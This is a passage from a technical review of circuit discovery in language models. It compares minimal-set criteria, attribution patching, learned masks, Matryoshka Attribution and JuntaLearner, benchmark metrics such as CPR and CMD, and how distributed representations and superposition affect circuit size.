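These results fit one mechanism with interchangeable parts better than they fit many separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that internal activations were interchangeable across the frequency bands. This is stronger evidence than equal accuracy alone, since different computations can give the same answers. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function, so the method can detect separate mechanisms.

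The findings are compatible with those of Méloux and colleagues. A core shared by different circuits helps to locate a mechanism, but a researcher could still interpret the components of that core in several ways.

A common core may also not be specific to the behaviour. Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. They took the top 10 per cent of components by attribution score for each prompt, then kept those that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts. When the components were attention heads and MLP blocks, the recurring ones made up a median of 89 per cent of a prompt's circuit. But removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

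With neurons as components, the difference was 29.4 points, so the circuits were much more specific. However, the recurring neurons made up only about 4 per cent of a prompt's circuit. The result also depended on the scoring method. Two attribution methods produced circuits of heads and blocks for the same task with an overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). Circuits that one of those methods produced for different tasks overlapped more, with an average of 0.56.

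Li and Subramani's circuits were top-ranked sets, not minimal sets. Searching for minimal sets might have removed some of the variation, but it would not have made the circuits specific to their tasks, because a component that every task needs belongs in every task's minimal circuit.

### Comparing sets by the predictions they allow

For regression, Zhang and colleagues measure how closely the spaces spanned by two sets of predictors line up:

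$$\tau(S_1, S_2) = \mathrm{trace}(P_1 P_2) = \sum_j \cos^2\theta_j$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the matrices that convert a target into its least-squares prediction from each set, and the $\theta_j$ are the angles between the two spaces. If the predictors are all uncorrelated, $\tau$ is the number of predictors the sets share. In the house-price data, one set contains age and the surveyor's floor area, and the other contains age and the register's floor area, so they share only age. Their similarity is 1 for age plus $0.99^2$ for floor area, or 1.98 out of a possible 2.

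Zhang and colleagues use the same idea to measure whether a selection is stable. They repeat the selection on $B$ random subsamples and compute

$$\pi(S) = \min_{z}\ \frac{1}{B}\sum_{\ell=1}^{B} \frac{\|P_\ell\, z\|_2^2}{\|z\|_2^2}$$

where $z$ ranges over all nonzero predictions that the set $S$ can make, and $P_\ell$ belongs to the set selected on subsample $\ell$. A set is stable if the selected sets can usually reproduce even the prediction that suits them least.

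Suppose the selection always includes age and picks each floor-area column half the time. Counting selections would give each floor-area column a stability of only 0.5, but under the new measure, age with either one scores 0.99. The two floor-area columns together score only 0.005, because no selected set captures the small difference between them. The measure therefore allows either column but not both. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm adds predictors while the set remains stable, and returns several such sets instead of one.

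This approach transfers easily to sparse probes but less easily to circuits. In the XOR network, $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ both output $x_2$ exactly, so one circuit could replace the other. Yet their linear similarity is zero if all four inputs are equally common, because $x_2$ is uncorrelated with both $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$. High similarity can also mislead, because exchanging the predictors may work only if the analyst refits the coefficients. To test whether circuits are interchangeable, a researcher would have to exchange the components and run the network, much as Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other conditions.

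### Collections of sets and probabilities

For unstable selections such as the hallucination neurons, a researcher could also report a Rashomon set, which is the collection of all nearly optimal sets. Liu and Lodi compute such collections for regression. In the XOR network, no component appears in all five subset-minimal circuits, so no single component is necessary for a faithful circuit.

A collection of minimal sets can become too long to read. If a set needs one component from each of ten interchangeable pairs, there are 1,024 equally good sets, but a list of the ten pairs would convey the same information. The collection also depends on the standard of faithfulness, and it may omit some sets if the search was incomplete.

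Williams and Hannig also assign each set a probability. In the house-price sample, the pair with the surveyor's column was about five times as probable as the pair with the register's. If no other set had a noticeable probability, the two pairs would have probabilities of about 0.83 and 0.17. An analyst can also add up the probabilities of all the sets that contain a given predictor. For age, the total is close to 1.

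Such probabilities reflect uncertainty from limited, noisy data. A network has no such noise once a researcher has fixed the prompts and the patching values. If two circuits are exactly faithful on every prompt, more prompts will never provide evidence for one over the other. Williams and Hannig's formula would also need a different measure of fit, because it divides by a power of the remaining error, which is zero for an exactly faithful circuit.

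A researcher could still estimate how often the search would select each circuit on a new sample of prompts, but this would measure the stability of the search. Two circuits could each be selected with probability 0.5 even if both were active on every prompt, so these probabilities would not show how often the model uses each circuit.

### From a minimal set to the mechanism

A researcher who finds a minimal circuit may conclude that it is the mechanism behind the behaviour. This conclusion needs six premises.

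1. A minimal circuit exists. This is always true, because the whole network is faithful to itself and has a finite number of subsets. For the same reason, it reveals nothing about the network. The minimal circuit could contain nearly every component.

2. The search found a minimal circuit. Most searches guarantee only quasi-minimality or local minimality, and the XOR network shows that a locally minimal circuit can be five times larger than necessary. A matching lower bound from blocking sets would justify this premise, but only under a monotonic rule.

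3. No other circuit is equally good. Méloux and colleagues found many faithful alternatives in very small networks. A defender could reply that the alternatives are variants of one mechanism, as they seem to be for copying in Pythia. That reply needs evidence from exchanging parts between circuits, and it moves the claim from a particular set to what the sets have in common.

4. The network relies on the minimal circuit and not on the components outside it. In the XOR network, $v_1$ is the unique smallest circuit, yet changing $v_2$ alone in the intact network changes the output. Williams and Hannig's simulation with nine active predictors had a similar result, since three or four of them were enough for prediction. The smallest circuit shows what could produce the behaviour, while the intact network may produce it with more components.

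5. The circuit is specific to the behaviour. Li and Subramani's results show that a circuit can matter for one task because it matters for nearly all of them. To support this premise, a researcher has to remove the circuit and measure other behaviours too.

6. The list of components explains how they produce the behaviour. In the network that Méloux and colleagues studied, a single circuit had hundreds of consistent interpretations. Interventions on intermediate values can eliminate some of these, but two different formulas for XOR passed that test perfectly in the same network.

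## Set-based search inside the network compared with component ranking

Finding the smallest circuit exactly is impractical in most networks, so researchers approximate it by ranking components separately or by training on whole sets of them.

### Scores from patching and gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each component from a single gradient calculation. Let $h$ be a component's activation on the original prompt, $h'$ its activation on the reference prompt, and $Y$ the measure of the behaviour. The estimate is

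$$\text{score} = (h - h')\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial h}$$

with the gradient taken on the original prompt. This assumes that $Y$ changes at a constant rate all the way from $h$ to $h'$. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to edges, multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input.

Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient with an average over $m$ inputs spaced evenly between the two prompts:

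$$\text{score} = (h - h')\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial h}\bigg|_{x^{(i)}}, \qquad x^{(i)} = x' + \tfrac{i}{m}(x - x')$$

The edge version is called EAP-IG. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses five interpolation steps. A variant that interpolates each layer's activations separately needs five steps per layer, or 60 for GPT-2 small.

These methods can score an OR gate differently. Suppose two heads each output 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the reference prompt, and the behaviour equals their sum, capped at 1. Patching either head alone leaves the behaviour at 1, so both exact scores are zero. Attribution patching also gives zero, because small changes have no effect when the sum is 2. Integrated gradients moves both heads from 0 to 1 together. The behaviour rises during the first half of this path and then stays flat, so each head scores 0.5. Integrated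 gradients therefore detects a redundancy that exact patching misses, but a ranking based on its scores would keep both heads when one is enough.

### Learned masks

A mask gives each component a value $z$ between 0 and 1 and replaces its activation $h$ with $zh + (1-z)h'$, where $h'$ is the patched activation. Setting $z$ to 1 keeps the component, and setting it to 0 patches it fully. Training adjusts all the values together to preserve the behaviour while keeping few components, so each value depends on which other components the mask keeps.

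The number of kept components is an L0 criterion, which gradient descent cannot minimise directly because a small change in $z$ usually leaves the count unchanged. Louizos and colleagues proposed a solution in 2018, the hard-concrete distribution, which makes each mask value random during training. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give the version that circuit researchers use:

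$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \theta\right), \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0,\ 1.2s - 0.1))$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\theta$ is the score that training adjusts, and $\beta$ controls how spread out the values are. The first formula gives a number between 0 and 1. The second stretches that range to run from -0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off both ends, so $z$ is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. The probability that a component is at least partly kept is

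$$P(z > 0) = \sigma(\beta(\theta + \log 11))$$

With $\beta = 1$, the probability of keeping a component is 92 per cent if its score is $\theta = 0$ and 7 per cent if its score is $\theta = -5$. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of kept components. It changes smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can reduce it.

Edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns such a mask over edges. The researcher chooses a target share of edges to remove, $t$, and training adds the penalty

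$$\lambda_1(t - r) + \lambda_2(t - r)^2$$

where $r$ is the share that the current mask is expected to remove. The multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ adjust during training to push $r$ towards the target. The rest of the objective measures how far the masked model's output probabilities are from those of the full model. Arora and colleagues also apply the method to whole components and call this node pruning.

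This method closely resembles best-subset selection with a fixed $k$, except that the network's weights don't change. It isn't guaranteed to find the best mask, and researchers have to train a separate mask for each circuit size they want.

### Matryoshka Attribution

Matryoshka Attribution trains one ordering of the components for all circuit sizes at once. Each component has a score $S_i$, initially zero, and every training step has four parts:

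1. Choose a random size $k$ between 1 and the number of components minus 1.
2. Set each mask value to $\sigma(S_i + c_k)$, where the constant $c_k$ makes the values add up to $k$.
3. Run the model with this mask and measure the logit difference between the right and wrong answers.
4. Adjust the scores to increase that difference.

With three components scored 2, 0 and -2, a set size of $k = 1$ gives mask values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and $k = 2$ gives about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every value rises with $k$, so a component never leaves the set as the set grows. The method needs no size penalty because the mask values always add up to $k$.

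Training mainly changes the scores of components near the boundary between kept and patched. Arora and colleagues prove that the first step of ordinary gradient descent ranks components, on average, in nearly the same order as a weighted form of integrated gradients. Later steps can change this order because the mask then depends on what the method has already learned.

### JuntaLearner

Matryoshka Attribution trains for faithfulness by patching everything outside the set, whereas JuntaLearner, by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, normally trains for necessity by patching the set itself. JuntaLearner gives each attention head a score, adds random noise to the scores and selects the $k$ heads with the highest totals. It then patches those heads, measures how much the behaviour weakens, and uses an approximate gradient to raise the scores of the heads that contribute.

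The set size shrinks during training. The default sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 for GPT-2 small, and 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7 for Llama 3.1 8B. The large sets used early on can reveal heads that matter only together, such as the two inputs of an OR gate, and the smaller sets used later help separate important heads from others that happened to be in the same sets. JuntaLearner can also hold some later components at their original values to stop backups from responding, but it does not do this by default.

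JuntaLearner bases its final ranking of heads on the sum of their gradients over all training steps. It rescales the gradients at each step and caps them so that one unusual draw cannot dominate the sum. The top $\ell$ heads form the circuit of size $\ell$, so JuntaLearner also returns nested sets.

The compute it needs does not depend on the number of candidate heads. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3 1.7B, however, training took two to eight times as long as exact patching.

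### How the benchmark measures circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues tests four models on the indirect-object task, addition, subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions and two sets of school science questions. It uses only the 12 model-task pairs in which the model does the task well. For each pair, it measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them. When a circuit includes a whole component, MIB counts all of that component's outgoing edges, so circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks look large.

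MIB summarises the results with two numbers. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD) are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

Circuits that match the model's average logit difference at every size have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. Faithfulness can exceed 1, which is called overshoot, because a circuit may leave out components that favour the wrong answer. If faithfulness were 5 at every size, CPR would be 5 and CMD would be 4, so the circuits would score very well on CPR and very badly on CMD.

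Both metrics give little weight to small circuits. Circuits with 50 to 100 per cent of the edges account for half of the total weight, and those with less than 10 per cent account for a tenth. Arora and colleagues point out that a random ordering gets a CPR of about 0.25 because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 over the second half of the range.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose the circuit recognition score, which caps faithfulness at 1 and averages it over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so circuits below 10 per cent get about two thirds of the weight. They score necessity similarly, using the top 1 to about 25 heads.

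### Early results on the benchmark

In the first results, from 2025, exact patching did not always beat its approximations, and a learned mask did not clearly beat exact patching or the approximations. The table gives the CMD for the three pairs on which Mueller and colleagues could run all the methods.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
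|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Random order | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Exact patching may have done badly on Qwen because the researchers ran it on fewer examples, since it was so slow. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many together. This would favour the learned mask, which is learned over many edges at once, but the mask was not the best method on any of the three pairs.

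Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that combining the two approaches worked better. One team initialized an edge-pruning mask with attribution scores and averaged the result with three kinds of EAP score. The combination had CPRs of 2.43, 1.88 and 1.19 on the same three pairs, compared with 1.85, 1.63 and 1.16 for EAP-IG.

Another team kept the attribution scores but improved the selection of edges. It removed edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data, and chose the circuit with integer programming instead of adding edges greedily. This gave some of the lowest CMD values, although on multiple choice with Llama 3.1 8B the CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Better selection can't recover interactions between edges that the scores missed, because each score still describes one edge.

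### Matryoshka Attribution's lead

Matryoshka Attribution leads the official MIB leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It beat the runner-up by at least 46 per cent on every pair. This shows that training over sets can find circuits that produce the right answer very strongly.

This result does not show that these circuits closely match the model. A circuit that matched the model exactly would score 1, but the average circuit's logit difference is several times the full model's. The training objective encourages this because it rewards increasing the logit difference without limit.

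Arora and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of CPR and add a metric called compactness. It measures how often a circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so a larger logit difference doesn't raise the score once the answer is right. On MIB's validation data, edge-level Matryoshka Attribution had a lower average compactness than EAP-IG (0.83 compared with 0.93) but a higher CPR (6.59 compared with 1.56). Choosing small sizes more often during training raised its compactness to 0.92 and lowered its CPR only to 6.29.

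For circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks, Arora and colleagues also tested a version of the method without learning. Learning raised the average CPR from 1.33 to 2.06 but compactness only from 0.47 to 0.48, so it changed how strongly the circuit preferred the right answer much more than how often it did.

### JuntaLearner and the sign of the score

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared methods on five tasks in three models, using only attention heads. The table gives the average circuit recognition score over the 15 task-model pairs. Specificity is necessity minus the average damage that removing the same heads does to the model's performance on the other tasks.

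| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching, by magnitude | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP, by magnitude | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The tuned version has an advantage over the others because it uses whichever of 24 to 76 settings had the highest reported score for each pair and each measure. The default version uses one setting per model and roughly ties with signed exact patching.

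A signed ranking puts the components that help the behaviour most at the top and those that oppose it at the bottom. A ranking by magnitude mixes the two together. Suppose three heads contribute 3, -2 and 1 to the logit difference. The top two by magnitude contribute 1 together, while the top two by signed score contribute 4. Patching the top two by magnitude also reduces the logit difference less, because removing the opposing head increases it.

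Losing the sign explains much of the poor performance of attribution rankings. Using the sign raises EAP's necessity score from 0.39 to 0.56. Replacing EAP's estimates with exact patching adds another 0.08, and the default version of JuntaLearner adds only 0.01 more. Some of the apparent failure under redundancy therefore comes from losing the sign, which a researcher can fix without searching over sets.

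The results varied by model. On GPT-2 small, JuntaLearner's default, signed exact patching and signed EAP scored within a few hundredths of one another on nearly every comparison, even though this model has the best-documented backup heads. On Llama 3.1 8B, the default beat every attribution method on all three measures, averaged over tasks. The comparison doesn't show whether redundancy explains this difference, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not measure how redundant each model's heads were.

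They consider the shrinking set size the clearest sign that sets matter. Using a statistical model of their training runs, they estimated that starting with large sets improved all three measures in every model, compared with training on one head at a time. But each estimated improvement was less than one standard deviation from zero, so this is weak evidence.

### How the choice of metric reverses rankings

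Which of the two set-based methods scores better depends on the metric. On MIB's 12 pairs, with circuits of heads and MLP blocks, Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR for faithfulness. JuntaLearner did much better on CMD, which penalises overshoot and is better when lower. Summing 1 minus the CMD over the pairs gives 9.1 out of a possible 12 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution, which correspond to average CMDs of 0.24 and 0.92. Random edge orderings, by comparison, have a CMD of about 0.7. Matryoshka Attribution again scored higher on the circuit recognition score, which ignores overshoot, because its faithfulness rose earlier.

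The training objectives also matter, because each method did better on the quantity it was trained for. In the comparison on 15 pairs, Matryoshka Attribution beat JuntaLearner's default on faithfulness in eight pairs, and the default won on necessity in twelve.

Metrics can rank two faithfulness curves in opposite orders even when there is little overshoot. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show two such curves for a grammar task in Qwen3 1.7B. One rises from the smallest circuits onward, and the other stays at zero until the circuit has about 1 per cent of the components and then overshoots slightly. The second has the better CPR, 1.01 against 0.94, and a marginally better CMD. The first has a much higher circuit recognition score, 0.76 against 0.59, and this ranking is more useful to a researcher who wants a small circuit.

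Rankings of gradient methods are just as unsettled. Relevance patching, a variant of attribution patching, changes how gradients pass through the network's nonlinear steps. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that it had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 8B and the second best on the other two. In Arora and colleagues' tests on heads and MLP blocks, its average CPR was only 0.72, compared with 1.30 for integrated gradients. Li and Subramani found an average rank correlation of 0.36 between the component scores from relevance patching and those from EAP-IG on the same prompts.

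Researchers also disagree about what CMD should penalise. Mueller and colleagues designed it to favour methods that find every component with a strong effect, including those that oppose the right answer. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that including opposing components lowers faithfulness and so worsens the CMD, even when the method has identified them correctly. The objection is fair for small circuits, in which a few opposing heads can cancel the effect of the rest. The smallest set that can produce an answer may leave out opposing components, but a description of how the model produces that answer should include them.

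### The cost of nested sets

Matryoshka Attribution and JuntaLearner both return nested sets, but the best sets of different sizes need not be nested, as the regression example with $x_3$ showed.

Arora and colleagues found some evidence that this limitation is small in practice. They trained masks separately at six to nine levels of sparsity and measured what share of the components in each smaller set also appeared in each larger one. The share averaged 90 per cent for node pruning and 97 per cent for a simpler mask with a lasso-type penalty. The lowest average for any pair of task and model was 80 per cent.

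Some overlap would occur by chance, since a set with most of the components will contain most of any smaller set. The masks also came from gradient searches that may have missed better, non-nested sets. Still, on the benchmark, combining separate masks from many levels of sparsity took about 50 times as much computation as Matryoshka Attribution and gave an average CPR 0.21 lower.

### A redundancy test for masks

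All these methods look for circuits that score well at a given size. Williams and Hannig's criterion instead asks whether a smaller set could replace the chosen one, and it can be restated for networks. Let $F(M)$ be the list of the model's outputs on all the prompts when a researcher keeps the components in mask $M$ and patches the rest. Let $d$ be a distance between two such lists, such as the root mean square difference in their logit differences. A mask $M$ passes the test if

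$$d(F(M'), F(M)) > \varepsilon \quad \text{for every mask } M' \text{ with fewer components than } M$$

A mask $M$ fails the test if a smaller mask can reproduce its output to within $\varepsilon$. As in regression, the smaller mask may include components outside $M$.

Because the network version doesn't refit anything, it rejects causal redundancy but not predictive redundancy. It can keep two identical heads if a later layer uses their sum, but it won't keep both inputs of an OR gate.

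A mask can also pass the test without being faithful. In the XOR network of Hadad and colleagues, the component $v_2$ alone outputs $x_1$, while the whole network outputs $x_2$. The only smaller mask is the empty one, which always outputs 0. So $v_2$ passes for small $\varepsilon$, although it is useless as a circuit. The test therefore has to be used with a measure of faithfulness.

The triangle inequality connects the two. Let $N$ be the full model's output. Suppose $M$ is within $\delta$ of the full model, and every smaller mask is farther than $\delta + \varepsilon$ from it. Then for any smaller mask $M'$,

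$$d(F(M'), F(M)) \ge d(F(M'), N) - d(F(M), N) > (\delta + \varepsilon) - \delta = \varepsilon$$

so $M$ passes. For example, if $M$ is 0.05 from the full model, the best smaller mask is 0.20 from it and $\varepsilon$ is 0.10, then $M$ passes because 0.20 is more than 0.15. If the best smaller mask were only 0.12 away, this argument would not settle the matter, and the researcher would have to compare the masks directly.

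A partial converse also holds. If $M$ is within $\delta$ of the full model and passes the test with $\varepsilon$ of at least $2\delta$, then $M$ is cardinally minimal among masks within $\delta$ of the model. Any smaller mask that faithful to the model would be within $2\delta$ of $M$, so $M$ would have failed the test.

These arguments require a true distance, so they do not hold for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between output probabilities, which violates the triangle inequality. A difference in average faithfulness satisfies the inequality, but it can be zero for two masks that give different outputs on every prompt.

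### What the test would cost

Proving that a mask is the smallest that works requires ruling out every smaller mask. For a circuit of ten heads in GPT-2 small, there are about $6 \times 10^{13}$ masks with nine heads or fewer. Checking a thousand per second would take about 1,900 years, and each check requires running the model on all the prompts.

Narrower searches take less compute. Comparing the circuit only with its own subsets takes 1,023 checks but misses replacements from outside the circuit. A shortlist of 20 heads that includes the circuit gives 431,910 masks smaller than the circuit, and checking them all is feasible for a small model.

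A researcher could also train a new mask with one component fewer than $M$, using $M$'s output as the target instead of the full model's. This would take about as much computation as learning any other mask. If the search found a mask within $\varepsilon$, that would prove $M$ is redundant. If it found none, $M$ could still be redundant, just as Williams and Hannig's search can mistakenly keep redundant sets. Checking a circuit taken from a ranking requires even less computation, because a circuit of ten components fails the check if the first nine already give nearly the same output.

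### Comparison with a size penalty

A size penalty chooses the mask that minimises

$$d(F(M), N) + \lambda|M|$$

where $|M|$ is the number of components kept. If $M$ is the exact minimum, any smaller mask must be at least $\lambda$ farther from the full model than $M$ is, or it would have a lower total. By the triangle inequality, the smaller mask is then at least $\lambda$ away from $M$. The exact minimum therefore passes the redundancy test for every $\varepsilon$ below $\lambda$.

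An exact solution to the size-penalized problem would thus already exclude redundant masks, with a tolerance set by the penalty per component. In regression, the separate test also avoids the noise in the data. It is less useful here because a researcher can measure the distance to the full model without noise.

The two criteria still treat large circuits differently. Under the penalty, a mask with 20 more components than another is chosen over it only if it is closer to the full model by at least $20\lambda$, while the redundancy test requires only that the two masks' outputs differ by more than $\varepsilon$. The penalty also selects a single mask, whereas several equally good masks can pass the test. A researcher can apply the test to a circuit from any source, including one found by hand.

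The test could be useful in practice because real searches do not find exact minimums. Edge pruning can stop at a mask with unnecessary components, and Matryoshka Attribution does not measure the distance to the full model. None of the methods compared on MIB or in the 15-pair comparison applies this test or epsilon-admissibility itself to a network, so their results can't show whether doing so would find smaller or more faithful circuits than a size penalty does.

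## Distributed representations and the choice of units

An L0 criterion counts components, so its result depends on what a researcher treats as one component. This choice matters most for distributed representations, which encode information in a pattern across many components rather than in any single one.

### One signal in 1,000 neurons

Suppose a signal $s$ equals 1 on half of the prompts and -1 on the other half. Each of 1,000 neurons outputs an exact copy, $a_i = s$, and a later layer averages the copies to produce the behaviour:

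$$y = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} a_i = s$$

A sparse probe needs only one neuron, because any of them gives the value of $s$, but a mask needs nearly all 1,000 because the later layer's weights stay fixed. If a researcher keeps $k$ neurons and patches the others to their mean of zero, the output is $ks/1000$, so a faithfulness of 0.95 requires keeping 950 neurons.

A researcher can also rotate the axes used to describe the layer so that one points along $u = (1, 1, \ldots, 1)/\sqrt{1000}$. The whole signal then lies on that axis, and the count falls to one.

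A count of one component is easy to obtain, because whenever a later layer computes a weighted sum of neurons, the weights define a single direction, and the activation along that direction determines the sum. The count is therefore informative only if the researcher fixed the directions before examining the behaviour, or uses the same directions for many behaviours.

Neurons are arguably the natural units of an MLP block, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. The residual stream has no preferred axes, because a researcher could rotate it and adjust the weights around it without changing the model's output.

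The criteria from the previous section don't give a useful mask size in this example. Removing one neuron changes the output by 0.001. If the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 or more, every mask with at least one neuron fails the redundancy test, because removing a neuron keeps the output within $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller, every mask passes. With a size penalty of $\lambda$ per neuron, the total for a mask of $k$ neurons is $1 - k/1000 + \lambda k$, which is lowest with all the neurons when $\lambda$ is below 0.001 and with none when it is above.

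### The same signal with noise

Real neurons are rarely exact copies of each other. Suppose each neuron outputs $a_i = s + 10e_i$, where the $e_i$ are independent noise with standard deviation 1. The best probe on $k$ neurons weights them equally and gets the sign of $s$ right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{k}/10)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Neurons kept | Correct sign | Average output of the mask, as a share of the full output |
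|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 62.4% | 1% |
| 100 | 84.1% | 10% |
| 250 | 94.3% | 25% |
| 500 | 98.7% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 100% |

The second column applies to the mask as well as the probe, since dividing a sum by 1,000 doesn't change its sign. So a researcher who measures the behaviour by counting right answers would accept a much smaller mask than one who measures the size of the logit difference. The direction $u$ alone gets 99.9 per cent of the signs right.

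Accuracy rises gradually as neurons are added, and it never levels off completely. The size of an L0 penalty therefore determines how many neurons are selected. The best linear prediction from $k$ neurons leaves a share $100/(100+k)$ of the signal's variance unexplained. If the objective is half of that share plus $\lambda$ per neuron, a $\lambda$ of 0.00125 selects 100 neurons, and a quarter of that penalty selects 300. Any 100 neurons are as good as any other 100, so there are about $6 \times 10^{139}$ equally good sets of that size.

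If instead ten neurons carried the signal and the other 990 carried only noise, accuracy would stop rising once those ten were selected. Plotting performance against $k$ is a simple way to check whether a behaviour has a natural size before reporting a minimal set.

### Superposition

One reason a network may spread information across neurons is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in very small networks in 2022. Two neurons can hold three features if each feature has its own direction:

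$$f_1 = (1, 0), \quad f_2 = (-0.5, 0.87), \quad f_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$$

A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only $f_2$ is active, the three dot products are -0.5, 1 and -0.5, so the layer correctly outputs 1 for $f_2$ and zero for the other two features. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are active together, the layer outputs 0.5 for each instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together, and Elhage and colleagues found that their networks used superposition when features were rare.

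Superposition makes circuits for different tasks share neurons. Both neurons are needed for $f_2$ and for $f_3$, so patching either one to disable a behaviour that uses $f_2$ would also damage a behaviour that uses $f_3$. Each behaviour has an L0 count of two over neurons but only one over features.

It also makes neurons correlated. On prompts where only $f_2$ varies, the two activations are always in the ratio -0.5 to 0.87, so they have a perfect negative correlation. The correlation is zero over text in which the three features are equally common and never coincide. A researcher who measures collinearity only on the prompts for a single behaviour may therefore find redundancy that comes from the choice of prompts.

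Anthropic (2023) looked for units other than neurons because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Work of this kind led many researchers to use SAE features instead of neurons as their units.

### Single-purpose neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) disputes the evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that first illustrated superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The paper re-examines that circuit and finds no neuron in a later layer that reads this combination of dog neurons.

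Cammarata also estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3 32B that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures seem to have grown out of a single job. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations a researcher includes and what counts as one job.

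Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to prompts about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases (the program is called John the Ripper). In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

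A job may need many neurons even if each neuron has only one job. In the 1,000-neuron example, all the neurons have the same single job. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers must usually change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Their results make a large set of neurons easier to interpret, but don't reduce its size.

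Other studies counted how many neurons a model needs at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model that sends each token through only a few of its many feedforward blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised prediction loss by just 2.9 per cent.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss and tested 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. These figures cover everything a model predicts, so a single behaviour may need far fewer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model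 makes verbs agree with their subjects. The per-token counts also come from ranking neurons by activation strength, and a search over sets might find smaller ones.

### A behaviour spread over many heads

Attention heads can show the same gradual pattern. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models learn a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. A prompt might label sentences about pleasant events "foo" and sentences about unpleasant ones "bar", then end with an unlabelled sentence. They measured the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. A difference of one nat means the right label is about 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one.

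In Qwen3 4B, about 20 heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the position of its label. When the model reaches the new sentence, about 90 heads in later layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, find the labels whose class matches and copy them. Another group of about two dozen heads, the brakes, works against the last label.

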